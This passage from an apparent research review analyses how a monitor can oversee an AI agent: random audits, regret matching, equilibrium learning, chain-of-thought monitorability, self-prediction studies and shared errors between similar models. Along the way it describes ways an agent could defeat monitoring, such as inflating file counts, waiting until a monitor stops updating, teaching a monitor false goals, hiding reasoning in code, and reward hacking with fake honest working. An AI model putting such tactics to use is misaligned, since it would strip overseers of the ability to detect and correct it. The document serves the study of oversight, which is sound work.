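Even a shared oracle would have to run on a real computer. Leike and colleagues, who describe their solution as "purely theoretical", prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning a program can approximate it with answers that converge to the right ones. The program numbers all possible queries. At stage *k* it writes trial answers to the first *k* of them, runs each program involved for *k* steps, and checks the results against the consistency rule. If it finds a conflict it can't repair at that stage, it changes earlier answers. Each answer eventually stops changing, but nobody can tell when it has.

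A better algorithm would not remove this uncertainty. Suppose a program could compute every answer of a reflective oracle to within a guaranteed error of 1/3. A second program could use it to work out the oracle's answer about the second program's own behaviour, then do the opposite. Because the second program never randomises, the oracle would have to give a definite yes or no, and either answer would be wrong. So no computable method can guarantee even this loose an error bound for every query.

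A real monitor has to decide by some deadline. It could not tell how far its forecast at that point was from the final one, and another hour of computing might reverse it. Two players who approximate the same oracle would also have to stop at the same stage to be sure of getting the same answers. If the monitor has a minute and the agent has a week, their provisional answers may differ, and then they no longer share an oracle.

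The convergence theorems also give no learning rate. They guarantee that play eventually stays close to an equilibrium, but not how soon. The bound on total error is very weak if the agent is complicated. A standard prior gives a strategy a weight of 1/2ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. For a program of a billion bits, which is small for a language model, the bound is 693 million nats. The monitor's forecast could then miss by more than 0.1 in as many as 69 billion rounds. The monitor might learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

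A monitor that can use itself as a reference has a much better starting point, because "the same as me" is a short description. If it gives this hypothesis a weight of one in a thousand and the agent is an exact copy, its predictions should be off by more than 0.1 in at most 691 rounds on average. The hypothesis would also have to include the agent's instructions, since a copy with different instructions follows a different policy. If the agent has been trained further, the monitor also needs a description of what changed, and the limit on these errors rises with the length of that description.

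## Guarantees that need no model of the agent

A monitor can guarantee a detection rate without predicting anything. In the audit game, a monitor that uses a hidden coin toss finds half the flaws on average against any agent.

### Checking at random

If the monitor has time to check *k* files out of *n*, it can draw the *k* files at random. The agent must choose which file to hide a flaw in without knowing the draw, so the monitor finds the flaw with probability *k*/*n* whichever file the agent chooses. A monitor that checks 10 files in 100 will miss a single flaw nine times out of ten. It is more likely to catch an agent that keeps trying. If the agent hides one flaw in each of 22 batches of this size, and the monitor makes a new draw for each batch, the chance that it misses every flaw is about 10%.

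If the monitor recognizes only 80% of the flaws it reads, the rate falls to 0.8 × *k*/*n*. The agent also must not control *n*. By splitting the same work into 200 files instead of 100, an agent could halve the detection rate of a monitor that always checks ten. A monitor that always checks a tenth of the files avoids this problem.

Some flaws do more harm than others. Suppose an undetected flaw does 3 units of harm in file A and 1 in file B. If the monitor checks A with probability *p* and B otherwise, the expected undetected harm is 3 × (1 − *p*) when the flaw is in A and *p* when it is in B.

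| Chance of checking A | Expected harm, flaw in A | Expected harm, flaw in B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Checking A three quarters of the time makes the two expected harms equal, which caps the expected harm at 0.75 wherever the flaw is. If a flaw in a third file would do only 0.5 units of harm, the monitor should never check that file, because even a flaw it was certain to miss there would do less than 0.75 units of harm. However, the monitor now finds only a quarter of the flaws in B, and somebody has to decide that a flaw in A is three times as bad as one in B.

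### What an accurate forecast would add

Random checking needs far weaker assumptions than a grain of truth, but it doesn't make use of any regularity in the agent's behavior. Suppose the agent puts the flaw in A 80% of the time. A monitor that knows this can catch 80% of the flaws by checking A in every round, while one that tosses a coin catches 50%. Checking A 80% of the time, to match the agent, catches only 68%. The difference can be much larger with more files. If an agent always puts the flaw in the same one of 100 files, a monitor that knows which file it is can catch every flaw, while one that checks a single file at random catches 1%.

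Always checking A offers no guarantee, however, because the agent may switch to B. A compromise is to check A 75% of the time, which catches 65% of the flaws if the agent keeps its habit and at least 25% whatever it does. Moving another ten percentage points of checks to A raises the detection rate against the habitual agent by six points and lowers the guaranteed rate by ten. If the agent will either keep its habit or always use B, checking A more than half the time raises the expected detection rate only when the monitor is more than 62.5% sure that the habit will last.

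### Regret matching

The monitor doesn't have to settle this in advance, because it can learn the agent's habits and keep a guarantee over the long run. Its regret for a file is the number of flaws it would have found by checking that file every time, minus the number it actually found. Under a no-regret rule, the average regret per round for every file shrinks to zero or below, whatever the agent does. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), credit the first such rule to James Hannan in 1957 and give a particularly simple one, a version of regret matching:

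1. In the first round, choose a file at random.
2. After each round, work out the regret for every file.
3. In the next round, choose among the files with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. If there are none, choose at random.

Here is how four rounds of the audit game might go.

| Round | Chance of checking A | Monitor checks | Flaw is in | Regret for A afterwards | Regret for B afterwards |
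|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | B | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | A | A | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | A | B | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | A | B | 1 | 1 |

In round five the monitor is back to even odds.

For this game the guarantee has a short proof. Let *a* and *b* be the regrets for A and B, both positive, and suppose the next flaw is in A. With probability *b*/(*a* + *b*) the monitor checks B and misses it, so *a* rises by 1. With probability *a*/(*a* + *b*) it checks A and finds it, so *b* falls by 1. The expected change in *a*² + *b*² is then

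[*b*(2*a* + 1) + *a*(1 − 2*b*)] / (*a* + *b*) = 1.

The result is the same if the flaw is in B. We count a negative regret as zero, and the expected change in *a*² + *b*² is then at most 1. So after *T* rounds *a*² + *b*² is at most *T* on average, and the expected regret for either file is at most √*T*, or 1/√*T* per round. The per-round bound is 10 percentage points after 100 rounds and 1 point after 10,000. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that no rule can shrink regret faster in general, because chance alone produces errors of about this size.

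Against the agent that uses A 80% of the time, the monitor can therefore expect to find at least 70% of the flaws in the first 100 rounds and at least 79% in the first 10,000, without being told about the agent's habit. Against any agent, one of the two files holds at least half the flaws, so the monitor can expect to find at least half, minus the same margin. The monitor does much better than the coin toss when the agent has a fixed preference, but may do no better when the agent follows a pattern. If the agent alternates between A and B, each file holds half the flaws, so the monitor is guaranteed only about half, while one that had noticed the pattern would find them all.

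There are two practical complications. First, Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure, unlike the version above, tends to repeat the last action. They note that opponents who know the procedure can keep the player's regrets positive, so it is the wrong version for a monitor that may face a hostile agent. Second, the monitor has to know where the flaws it missed were. With two files, a clean file A means that the flaw is in B, but with 100 files, a clean one leaves 99 candidates. Hart and Mas-Colell describe a variant that estimates the missing payoffs from the rounds in which the player did choose the other action, but their result for it concerns players who all use the procedure.

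### What an average can hide

Suppose an agent puts a trivial flaw in A in each of the first 999 rounds, then a disastrous one in B in round 1,000. A monitor using regret matching settles on checking A early on, so it finds nearly all the trivial flaws but misses the disastrous one. Its regret is about 1 over the whole run, or 0.001 per round, because always checking A would have missed the disastrous flaw too. A monitor that tossed a coin in every round would have missed about 500 trivial flaws but had an even chance of catching the disastrous one.

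Counting harm instead of flaws is of limited help, because the bound on regret grows with the largest possible harm. If an ordinary flaw counts as 1 unit of harm and a disaster as 1,000, the bound on regret per round is 1,000/√*T*. After a million rounds the bound is still 1, equal to the harm of an ordinary flaw in every round. A better remedy is to choose which file to check by tossing a coin in a fixed share of rounds, say 20%, so that each file has at least a 10% chance of being checked in every round. In the long run this lowers detection of the habitual agent from 80% to 74%, which seems acceptable if disasters are possible.

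Regret also doesn't account for how the agent would have reacted to different monitoring. Suppose the monitor from the earlier example, which loses 0.2 for each check and 1 for each missed violation, faces an agent that complies as long as the monitor has checked at least a quarter of recent rounds. Checking a quarter of the time loses 0.05 per round and prevents every violation. But the record then contains no violations, so by the regret calculation the monitor would have done better never to check. A no-regret monitor therefore can't keep checking at this rate, and will cut its checks until the agent starts violating again. The guarantee ensures only that its average loss won't end up above about 0.2 per round, the loss from always checking, which is four times what it could have achieved.

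A monitor with an accurate model of the agent would recognize that the agent complied because of the checks. Failing to account for this may be the most serious weakness of no-regret learning for oversight, since deterrence is a large part of the purpose of checks.

### Random search for an equilibrium

When the game isn't zero-sum, the right rate of checking may depend on the agent's payoffs. An agent that gains 1 from an unchecked violation and loses 1 if caught has nothing to gain on average from violating once the monitor checks half the time. If it gains 3 instead, the monitor has to check three quarters of the time. A monitor that doesn't know the payoffs can't calculate this rate, so it would have to find it by trial and error.

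In 2003, two years after their impossibility theorem for exactly rational players, Foster and Young, in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, described players who are only almost rational and who can start from any beliefs. Young gives a simple version of the rule:

1. Pick a hypothesis at random about how often the opponent chooses each action.
2. Play a smoothed best response, which favors the best action but gives the others some probability.
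3. In each round, start a test with probability 1/*s*, where *s* is a large number.
4. During a test, record the opponent's choices for *s* rounds. If their frequencies differ from the hypothesis by more than a tolerance τ, return to step 1. Otherwise keep the hypothesis and return to step 2.

This monitor uses a very crude model, which assumes that the agent draws its actions with fixed odds and ignores history. That assumption is false whenever the agent is learning too. Even so, the monitor doesn't need a prior that contains the truth. For any ε above zero, if *s* is large enough and τ small enough, the players are in an ε-equilibrium in at least a share 1 − ε of all rounds. If they raise *s* and lower τ slowly enough, play converges in probability to the set of equilibria, in any finite game with any number of players. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang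 and Wu, 2025) adds a second reason to switch by having players with low payoffs explore more often. Play then ends up near the equilibria that give the worst-off player the most.

Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, removed the model altogether. They describe the player as someone who draws each action from a hat full of tickets and is sometimes interrupted by the telephone:

1. Choose a hat, which is a set of odds for the actions, and use it for a "day" of many rounds.
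2. In a small random share of rounds (the phone calls), ignore the hat and pick any action with equal probability.
3. At the end of the day, compare the average payoff from the hat with the average payoff from each action during the calls.
4. If some action did better than the hat by more than a tolerance τ, choose a new hat at random. Otherwise keep the old one.

The player needs only its own payoffs. It doesn't have to see what the opponent did, or know that there is an opponent. Foster and Young prove that in any finite two-player game, with suitable settings, the players are in an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late time.

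In the audit game with τ at 0.05, suppose the monitor checks A 70% of the time and the agent tosses a coin to choose between A and B. The agent's flaws get past the monitor half the time, but they would get past 70% of the time if they were all in B. The agent's regret is therefore 0.2, which exceeds τ, so it draws a new hat. The monitor would keep its hat. Both players keep their hats only if the distances of their two odds from 50% add up to no more than ten percentage points.

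Random search is necessary because sensible adjustments can cycle forever. If the monitor favors A, the agent may move to B, the monitor follows, and the agent moves back to A. A random draw can land anywhere, including near the equilibrium, and inertia then keeps the players there. They can't tell that they have arrived, because neither knows the other's payoffs, and an unlucky day can make them leave. Foster and Young proved that the players take much longer on average to leave than to get there.

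Getting there can still take a very long time. If both players draw new hats at random, they land on a pair they will both keep about 1% of the time. A player needs about 2,500 calls per file to measure each file's payoff with a standard error of 0.01, so if calls make up 5% of rounds, a day lasts 100,000 rounds. A hundred such days is ten million rounds. The monitor then finds about half the flaws, which it could have done from the start by tossing a coin.

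The result also assumes that both players follow the rule, whereas the guarantee for regret matching holds against any agent. Schipper (2015) shows in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* that an agent may have good reason not to follow the rule. In one example, a player has an action that is best for it whatever its opponent does, and its payoff in the resulting equilibrium is 13. If it instead acts as though it preferred its other action, an opponent that can't see its payoffs adapts, and the player gets 15. An agent could likewise teach a monitor to expect goals that the agent doesn't have.

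### What a short record rules out

Foster and Young's rules combine random search with some record of the past. Hart and Mas-Colell worked out how much of each a player needs. They study uncoupled rules, in which a player may use its own payoffs and the other players' actions, but not their payoffs. A monitor that doesn't know its agent's goals is in this position.

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies players who can't see each other's payoffs and who adjust their strategies smoothly, without randomness, based only on the current state of play. It proves that no such rule reaches equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Its example has three players in a ring, each of whom wants to choose differently from the next. A player's equilibrium odds depend on a neighbor's payoffs, which it can't see. When the other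 two are at even odds, almost any nearby odds of its own might be the right ones, so its rule has to leave it where it is. The rule therefore doesn't correct small errors, and the equilibrium is unstable. The theorem doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum games, such as the audit game, because each player's payoffs reveal the other's.

*Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that randomness alone is not enough for players who remember only a fixed number of recent rounds. To apply the argument to the audit game, suppose the monitor remembers ten rounds, and in all ten it checked A and found the flaw there. If the agent is playing the audit game, this was a coincidence (a chance of about one in a million), and the monitor should keep tossing a coin. But the agent may prefer A whatever the monitor does, and then the monitor should always check A.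 The monitor's own payoffs and its record of the last ten rounds are the same in both cases, so it must behave the same way in both, and in one of them it will be wrong. A longer record makes the coincidence rarer, but it will still happen eventually. Therefore, no uncoupled rule with a fixed, finite recall can make the players' behavior converge in every game, even to an approximate equilibrium.

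The limit applies to recall of recent play, not to finite memory in general. Hart and Mas-Colell also construct a rule that converges to an approximate equilibrium in every game, with a finite memory that the player can use for notes. The players search at random until a stretch of play repeats and each finds its own part close to a best reply. They then store the frequencies from that stretch and use them forever. This would be a poor design for a monitor, because once it had stored its frequencies it would never look at the evidence again. An agent could wait for that moment and then change its behavior.

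If a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, players can reach one by remembering only the last two rounds. Each player repeats their last action if no player changed action between those rounds and their own action was a best reply. Otherwise, they choose at random. In the earlier game where the agent reports in one of two logs and the monitor reads one, two players using this rule settle on the same log after ten rounds on average.

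Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that exhaustive experimentation is a key part of rules that reach equilibrium. Even banning the action that currently looks worst can prevent convergence. A monitor that experiments this freely will sometimes leave the most dangerous file unchecked as an experiment, which its operators may not allow.

### When the agent gains from being overseen

The log game is easy because both players want the same thing. The Oversight Game of Overman and Bayati extends this idea to an agent and a human overseer whose interests may differ. The human can replace an action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks first and the human chooses to oversee it rather than trust it.

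The main theorem has two conditions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that whenever one player changes its policy, its expected reward changes by exactly as much as a single shared quantity, the potential. The second, the ask-burden assumption, is that the part of the human's reward outside the potential doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to acting.

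If the agent gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the potential rises by the same amount. The human's reward changes by that amount plus a term that the ask-burden assumption keeps nonnegative. So the human can't lose, and the proof doesn't require anyone to forecast what the agent will do.

The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward. If each player's reward instead differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 4, out of a possible total of 100 if the shared reward is at most 1 per step.

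The audit game can't meet these conditions. If the flaw is in A and the monitor is checking A, the agent gains 1 by moving the flaw to B, the monitor gains 1 by following, the agent gains 1 by moving the flaw back to A, and the monitor gains 1 by following again. The potential would have to rise by 4 over this cycle, yet end at its original value because the players are back where they started.

Overman and Bayati tested the idea with two language models of equal capability. Both were versions of the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained separately, one as the agent and the other in the human's place as overseer. The tasks came from 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock and the user's instructions leave out something important. Neither model saw the other's choice before making its own. Over ten training runs, the agent learned to ask at 99.4%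 of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer learned to oversee at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

The two models coordinated well, but they were trained on the same reward, which already penalized the risky steps. The experiment shows that equally capable models can learn when to involve each other if they share a goal. In deployment, the theorem's guarantee to the human holds only if the agent's real goals match the reward its designers wrote down. A monitor that checks files at random doesn't need any information about the agent's goals.

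## Whether a model predicts its own copy best

A monitor that models its agent could use itself as the starting model if the two have the same weights. Modeling the agent should be easier if the monitor can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer or action. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much accuracy a monitor can lose if its model of the agent is wrong.

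### Two sources of error

The monitor in the analysis sees the agent's instructions and chain of thought, but not the output. It has to predict whether the output will have some property, such as cheating on a test. In effect, it predicts what the agent will produce and judges whether each possible output would count as cheating. An ideal monitor does both perfectly, so the probability it assigns to cheating is the best anyone could give from the same instructions and chain of thought.

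A real monitor's probability will usually be different. The misspecification error is the KL divergence between the ideal monitor's probabilities and the real monitor's, averaged over the agent's work. If accuracy is the share of cases in which a monitor's yes-or-no verdict is right, then

loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 × misspecification error).

An error of 0.02 nats allows a loss of √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. An error of 0.005 nats allows a loss of 10 points. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than one point requires an error below 0.00005 nats.

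Losses this large can happen. Suppose that after a certain piece of reasoning, the agent cheats 60% of the time. The ideal monitor predicts cheating and is right 60% of the time. A monitor that puts the probability just under 50% predicts honest work and is right 40% of the time, so an error of only 0.0201 nats lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points. But if the ideal probability is 70% and the monitor's is 60%, the error is about the same and the monitor loses no accuracy, because both would predict cheating.

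The misspecification error is at most the sum of the information gap and the elicitation error. The information gap is the average KL divergence between the agent's real probabilities for its outputs and the monitor's forecast of them. The elicitation error, named for the task of getting the right judgment out of a model, is the average divergence between the correct judgment of an output and the monitor's judgment of it. Only the elicitation error applies to a monitor that waits for the finished output, because it doesn't have to predict that output.

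The information gap is limited if the monitor's prior gives some weight to the agent's true policy, a condition called a "grain of truth". If that weight is one in a million, the monitor's total KL divergence is at most 13.8 nats, which averages 0.0138 nats per round over 1,000 rounds. At that average, a monitor that judges every output perfectly could still lose up to 17 points of accuracy. Over 100,000 rounds, the limit falls to 1.7 points.

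Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two parts for current models, because these models are not very good at hiding information in their reasoning. They point to monitors that failed because they were distracted by a misleading excuse or followed planted instructions. This is a judgment about past failures rather than a measurement of the two parts.

### Running the agent's own policy

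If the monitor uses the agent's own policy as its forecast, the information gap is zero and only elicitation error remains. Anwar and colleagues call this setup policy-as-monitor and use it to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to write its reasoning in a hidden code is best monitored by itself. An outside monitor can't read the code, but the agent's own policy will produce the output that the coded reasoning normally leads to.

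The result is true by definition, so its usefulness depends on which real monitors meet its condition. The monitor would need a copy of the agent with the same weights, instructions, conversation, tool results and sampling settings. To estimate the probabilities, it would have to run the copy many times from the agent's reasoning to an output and judge each output. In the example where the agent cheats 60% of the time, a monitor that runs the copy 25 times and goes with the majority will wrongly conclude about 15% of the time that the agent is more likely not to cheat. This lowers the monitor's accuracy from 60% to about 57%, even if it judges every output perfectly.

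A reviewer built on the same model doesn't normally do any of this. It responds to its own instructions, such as a request to look for signs of cheating. Its judgments about the agent may depend little on what it would do in the agent's place.

The monitor's weights can also come to differ from the agent's. In two of the training experiments by Anwar and colleagues, the monitor and the agent started as the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only the agent was trained further. In one experiment, the agent was trained on hard math problems and got full marks for either the correct answer or any negative number. It learned to write what looked like honest working and then give a negative answer. The monitor's accuracy dropped sharply, although the reward did not penalize the agent for revealing the trick.

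Even a copy with identical weights doesn't help much in predicting a model if the copy is run in a situation that only resembles the real one. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried to forecast how models would behave on nine tests by running each model on new scenarios similar to those in the test. The average correlation between forecast and behavior was only 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It reached 0.56 on one test, whose scenarios tempt an agent into acts such as blackmail. A company that reruns its agent on something like the real task may therefore learn much less than you would expect from the zero information gap.

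The accuracy bound also compares the monitor with the ideal monitor of that chain of thought, not with whether the agent actually cheats. If the agent's reasoning looks the same whether or not it will cheat, and it cheats half the time, the ideal monitor is right only half the time. Even a monitor that runs the agent's policy, and so has no information gap, does no better.

Anwar and colleagues also show that the best monitor that reads the reasoning beats the best monitor that reads only the instructions by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the average number of nats that the reasoning reveals about the property. If *I* is 0.005, the limit is 10 percentage points. Training can raise this limit. When the researchers added a reward for reasoning that made the output more predictable, the math agent never started using the negative-number trick.

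### Asking a model about itself

Running the agent again can take as much compute as the original work, so it would be useful if a copy could answer questions about what the agent would do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this on models that are now old. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its output would be if it had to continue a certain list of animals. The model had to answer without a chain of thought. They found the right answer by running the same model on the list.

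Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. GPT-4o scored 32.6%, even though running it on the list would have given the right answer almost every time. Being able to produce a behavior therefore gave the models little ability to describe it.

The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and trained a second model on those same examples. They tested both on datasets that neither had trained on.

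| | Accuracy in predicting Llama 70B | Accuracy in predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicts itself better than the other one does, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% as it trained on more examples, so a shortage of examples can't explain it either. Models trained on their own behavior were also better at estimating probabilities. On the animal lists, the average deviation of Llama's estimates fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it trained on its own behavior, but only to 21.3 after training on another model's.

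In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from another company's model. They gave it no new information about how it would now answer hypothetical questions. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, so they had at least partly followed the change.

The advantage didn't extend to the questions most useful for monitoring. The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about the length of a response, the main character of a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review. When predicting whether Llama would give way if a user questioned its answer, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, against a baseline of 50%.

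Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised the more basic objection that a model may predict itself best only because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Testing this required pairs of nearly identical models, so their 21 open models included some that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training.

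Researchers measured the probabilities each model gave to pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and separately asked it which sentence was better English. They then compared every model's answers with every model's probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. The match depended on how similar the two models were, and after allowing for that, a model's match with itself was slightly weaker than expected. None of the correlations was above 0.25. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, showed the same pattern.

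The study shows that comparing Llama with GPT-4o can't separate self-knowledge from resemblance. But its models weren't trained in self-prediction, so it doesn't show that Binder's trained models lacked an advantage. Lindsey suggests in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that both results can be right. On this view, models predict themselves best because they can use their learned abstractions, which requires no awareness of their own processing.

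Some newer evidence supports self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its own answer helps another model predict what the first will do next. In every model family tested, these explanations helped more than those written by outside models, even stronger ones. However, the outside models came from other families, so resemblance could also explain this result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

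### What a separate copy could use

A model might predict itself well for three reasons, which have different consequences for a monitor. It may have privileged access, meaning it can use information about itself that outsiders can't get. It may simulate itself by working out what it would do and then describing the result. Or it may just resemble the model it is predicting.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a strict test for privileged access. A model's report about its internal state must be more reliable than anything a third party could achieve with the same or less computing. They applied the test to temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Four models wrote a sentence and then said whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always said "high" when asked for a crazy sentence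 and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their reports were no more accurate than chance, and no better than another model's guess from the same sentence.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found similar problems in more recent studies that had reported introspection. One study gave models false statements, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and measured from their activations (the numbers inside the network) how strongly each model favored its own knowledge or the false statement. The models then had to predict which of three groups each case fell into. On one version of the task, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. But a simple classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", got 50% and 57% respectively. The models could therefore have done this well without introspecting.

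Singh and colleagues also examined a test in which researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it detects anything. They added trials that used only the prompt to push the model toward the concept. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, which suggests that they detected something unusual but not its source.

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires more than privileged access. The model must also represent its own states as states, and self-simulation would not show that it does. A monitor doesn't need to meet this second requirement because it only has to predict the agent's behavior correctly, and an accurate simulation is as useful for that as self-awareness.

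A separate copy of an agent can't read the agent's internal states as it runs, but it may be able to reconstruct them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) defines strict privileged access as access to something in a model's internal states that an observer can't reliably recover from the model's input and output texts. An observer with the same weights can run the complete text through the network and recompute nearly the same activations. It can't do this if some of the text is missing, and it can't know random draws that the agent has yet to make. So, given the full text, a copy can recover much that an unrelated model can't.

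Aoki and colleagues also tested whether models can control such states. Each model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score calculated from its activations. It had to raise the score without being told what it measured. The effects were small and varied between models and datasets. This is mildly reassuring about monitors that read activations, since an agent that could control its activations well could hide from them.

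A copy can also use self-simulation. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might first work out internally that it would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", and then report that the second letter is "u". Long outputs probably don't fit into one such internal step, which would explain why the models failed on stories and reviews. A monitor can instead write out the whole story by running the copy, but this is the policy-as-monitor arrangement, which has strict conditions and takes the full compute of running the copy.

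Resemblance is the easiest of the three to use, because it needs neither identical weights nor the agent's full record. If the advantage comes only from resemblance, a closely related model should predict the agent about as well as an exact copy would. The agent can also use this resemblance to predict its monitor, as the theory of functional similarity would suggest.

### Forecasts of new situations

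Blandfort and Pawar's main experiment is closer to what a monitor needs. It uses nine tests of behavior such as lying under pressure, cheating for reward and breaking a company's policy. For each test, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model misbehaved under different conditions and asked for forecasts of those rates. One test measures how often a model drops a correct answer when a user objects, with a separate rate for each school subject. They tested 12 models, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two.

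| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast for itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, with its own record on other conditions | 0.19 |
| The same, with the exact test questions instead | 0.24 |
| Its forecast for capable AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts for themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
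| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and averaging how other models had behaved worked much better than either. A model's answers fitted its own behavior only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behavior. The latest models from three companies showed no clear improvement. Models were also more flattering about themselves: on tests where a high rate means harm, a model's forecast for itself was 15 percentage points lower than its forecast for a generic agent.

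The average of other models works as a predictor because models tend to fail under the same conditions. On one of the tests of agents following a policy, where the models differed most, the average had a correlation of −0.09, and the model's own forecast from the exact questions had one of only 0.11. A monitor would gain most from knowing its particular agent in these cases, but nothing in the study predicted them well.

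Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at the kind of forecast they were trained on, but the training also changed their behavior, so their forecasts partly described how they had behaved before it. A company can avoid this problem by training a separate copy as the monitor and leaving the agent unchanged.

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a copy of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, to predict the original's behavior. The copy read a prompt along with the original's reasoning and answer. It then forecast how likely the original was to give the same answer if run again, and how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer. To produce the training data, they ran the original ten times on each prompt and on each shortened version. They compared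 the copy with two much larger commercial models that read the same material, and scored all three by how well they ranked the cases, again with 1 as perfect.

| Forecaster | Removing part of the prompt | Same answer on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy | 0.731 | 0.571 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.672 | 0.305 |
| Simple signal from the agent's own network | 0.160 | 0.129 |
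| Random guesses | 0 | 0 |

The simple signal was the attention from the agent's final answer to each part of the prompt or, for reruns, the probability the agent gave to its answer. The trained copy clearly beat this signal, and needed less than a ten-thousandth of the commercial models' computing. But when Levy and colleagues asked the untrained OLMo to read its own reasoning and make the forecasts, it did substantially worse than both commercial models, so having the agent's weights helped little without the training.

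The trained copy also did poorly on unfamiliar data. When the researchers left one of their three datasets out of its training, its score for reruns on that dataset was between 0.005 and 0.242, though 600 or fewer further training steps raised all of these scores. A monitor trained on an agent's routine work may therefore be poor at predicting what the agent will do on its first unusual task.

The agent's weights did help as a starting point. A network of the same design trained from random weights scored 0.534 instead of 0.723 on removing parts of the prompt, and 0.477 instead of 0.568 on reruns. But a random network also lacks what a language model normally learns in pretraining, so this comparison doesn't show whether the agent's own weights are a better starting point than those of another trained model.

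*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied a related kind of forecast, in which the forecaster predicts whether an edit to a prompt will change a model's behavior. The researchers looked for unexpected behavior in real conversations and edited the prompts to test what caused it. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

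Three tools for reading a model's activations did not improve the forecasts of an outside model that had already read the conversation. Training a model to forecast how edits would change its own answers did improve its forecasts, including on conversations from a new source. The trained models also got better at predicting whether removing a planted hint from the prompt would change their answer. Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that the improvement required privileged access, and a model could also improve by learning which kinds of edit usually matter.

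## Shared mistakes and leniency between similar models

A monitor that runs the agent's own policy has no information gap, but it can still misjudge the agent's output. If the two models are similar, the monitor may accept a mistake for the same reason the agent made it. How often this happens depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

### Measuring the overlap

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Error consistency corrects for this. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on it to compare language models. Let *o* be the observed share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be their accuracies. If their errors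 were independent, this share would be

*e* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂),

and error consistency is

*k* = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

The measure of error overlap is 0 when the models share only as many errors as expected by chance, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same items.

Suppose an agent and its monitor each get 10% of items wrong, so *e* = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If their errors are independent, both fail on 1% of items, and the monitor shares 10% of the agent's mistakes. If *k* is instead 0.5, then *o* = 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.91, and exactly one model fails on the other 9% of items. Because their error rates are equal, the agent alone fails on half of these, or 4.5% of all items. Both models therefore fail on 10% − 4.5% = 5.5% of items, and the monitor shares 55% of the agent's mistakes.

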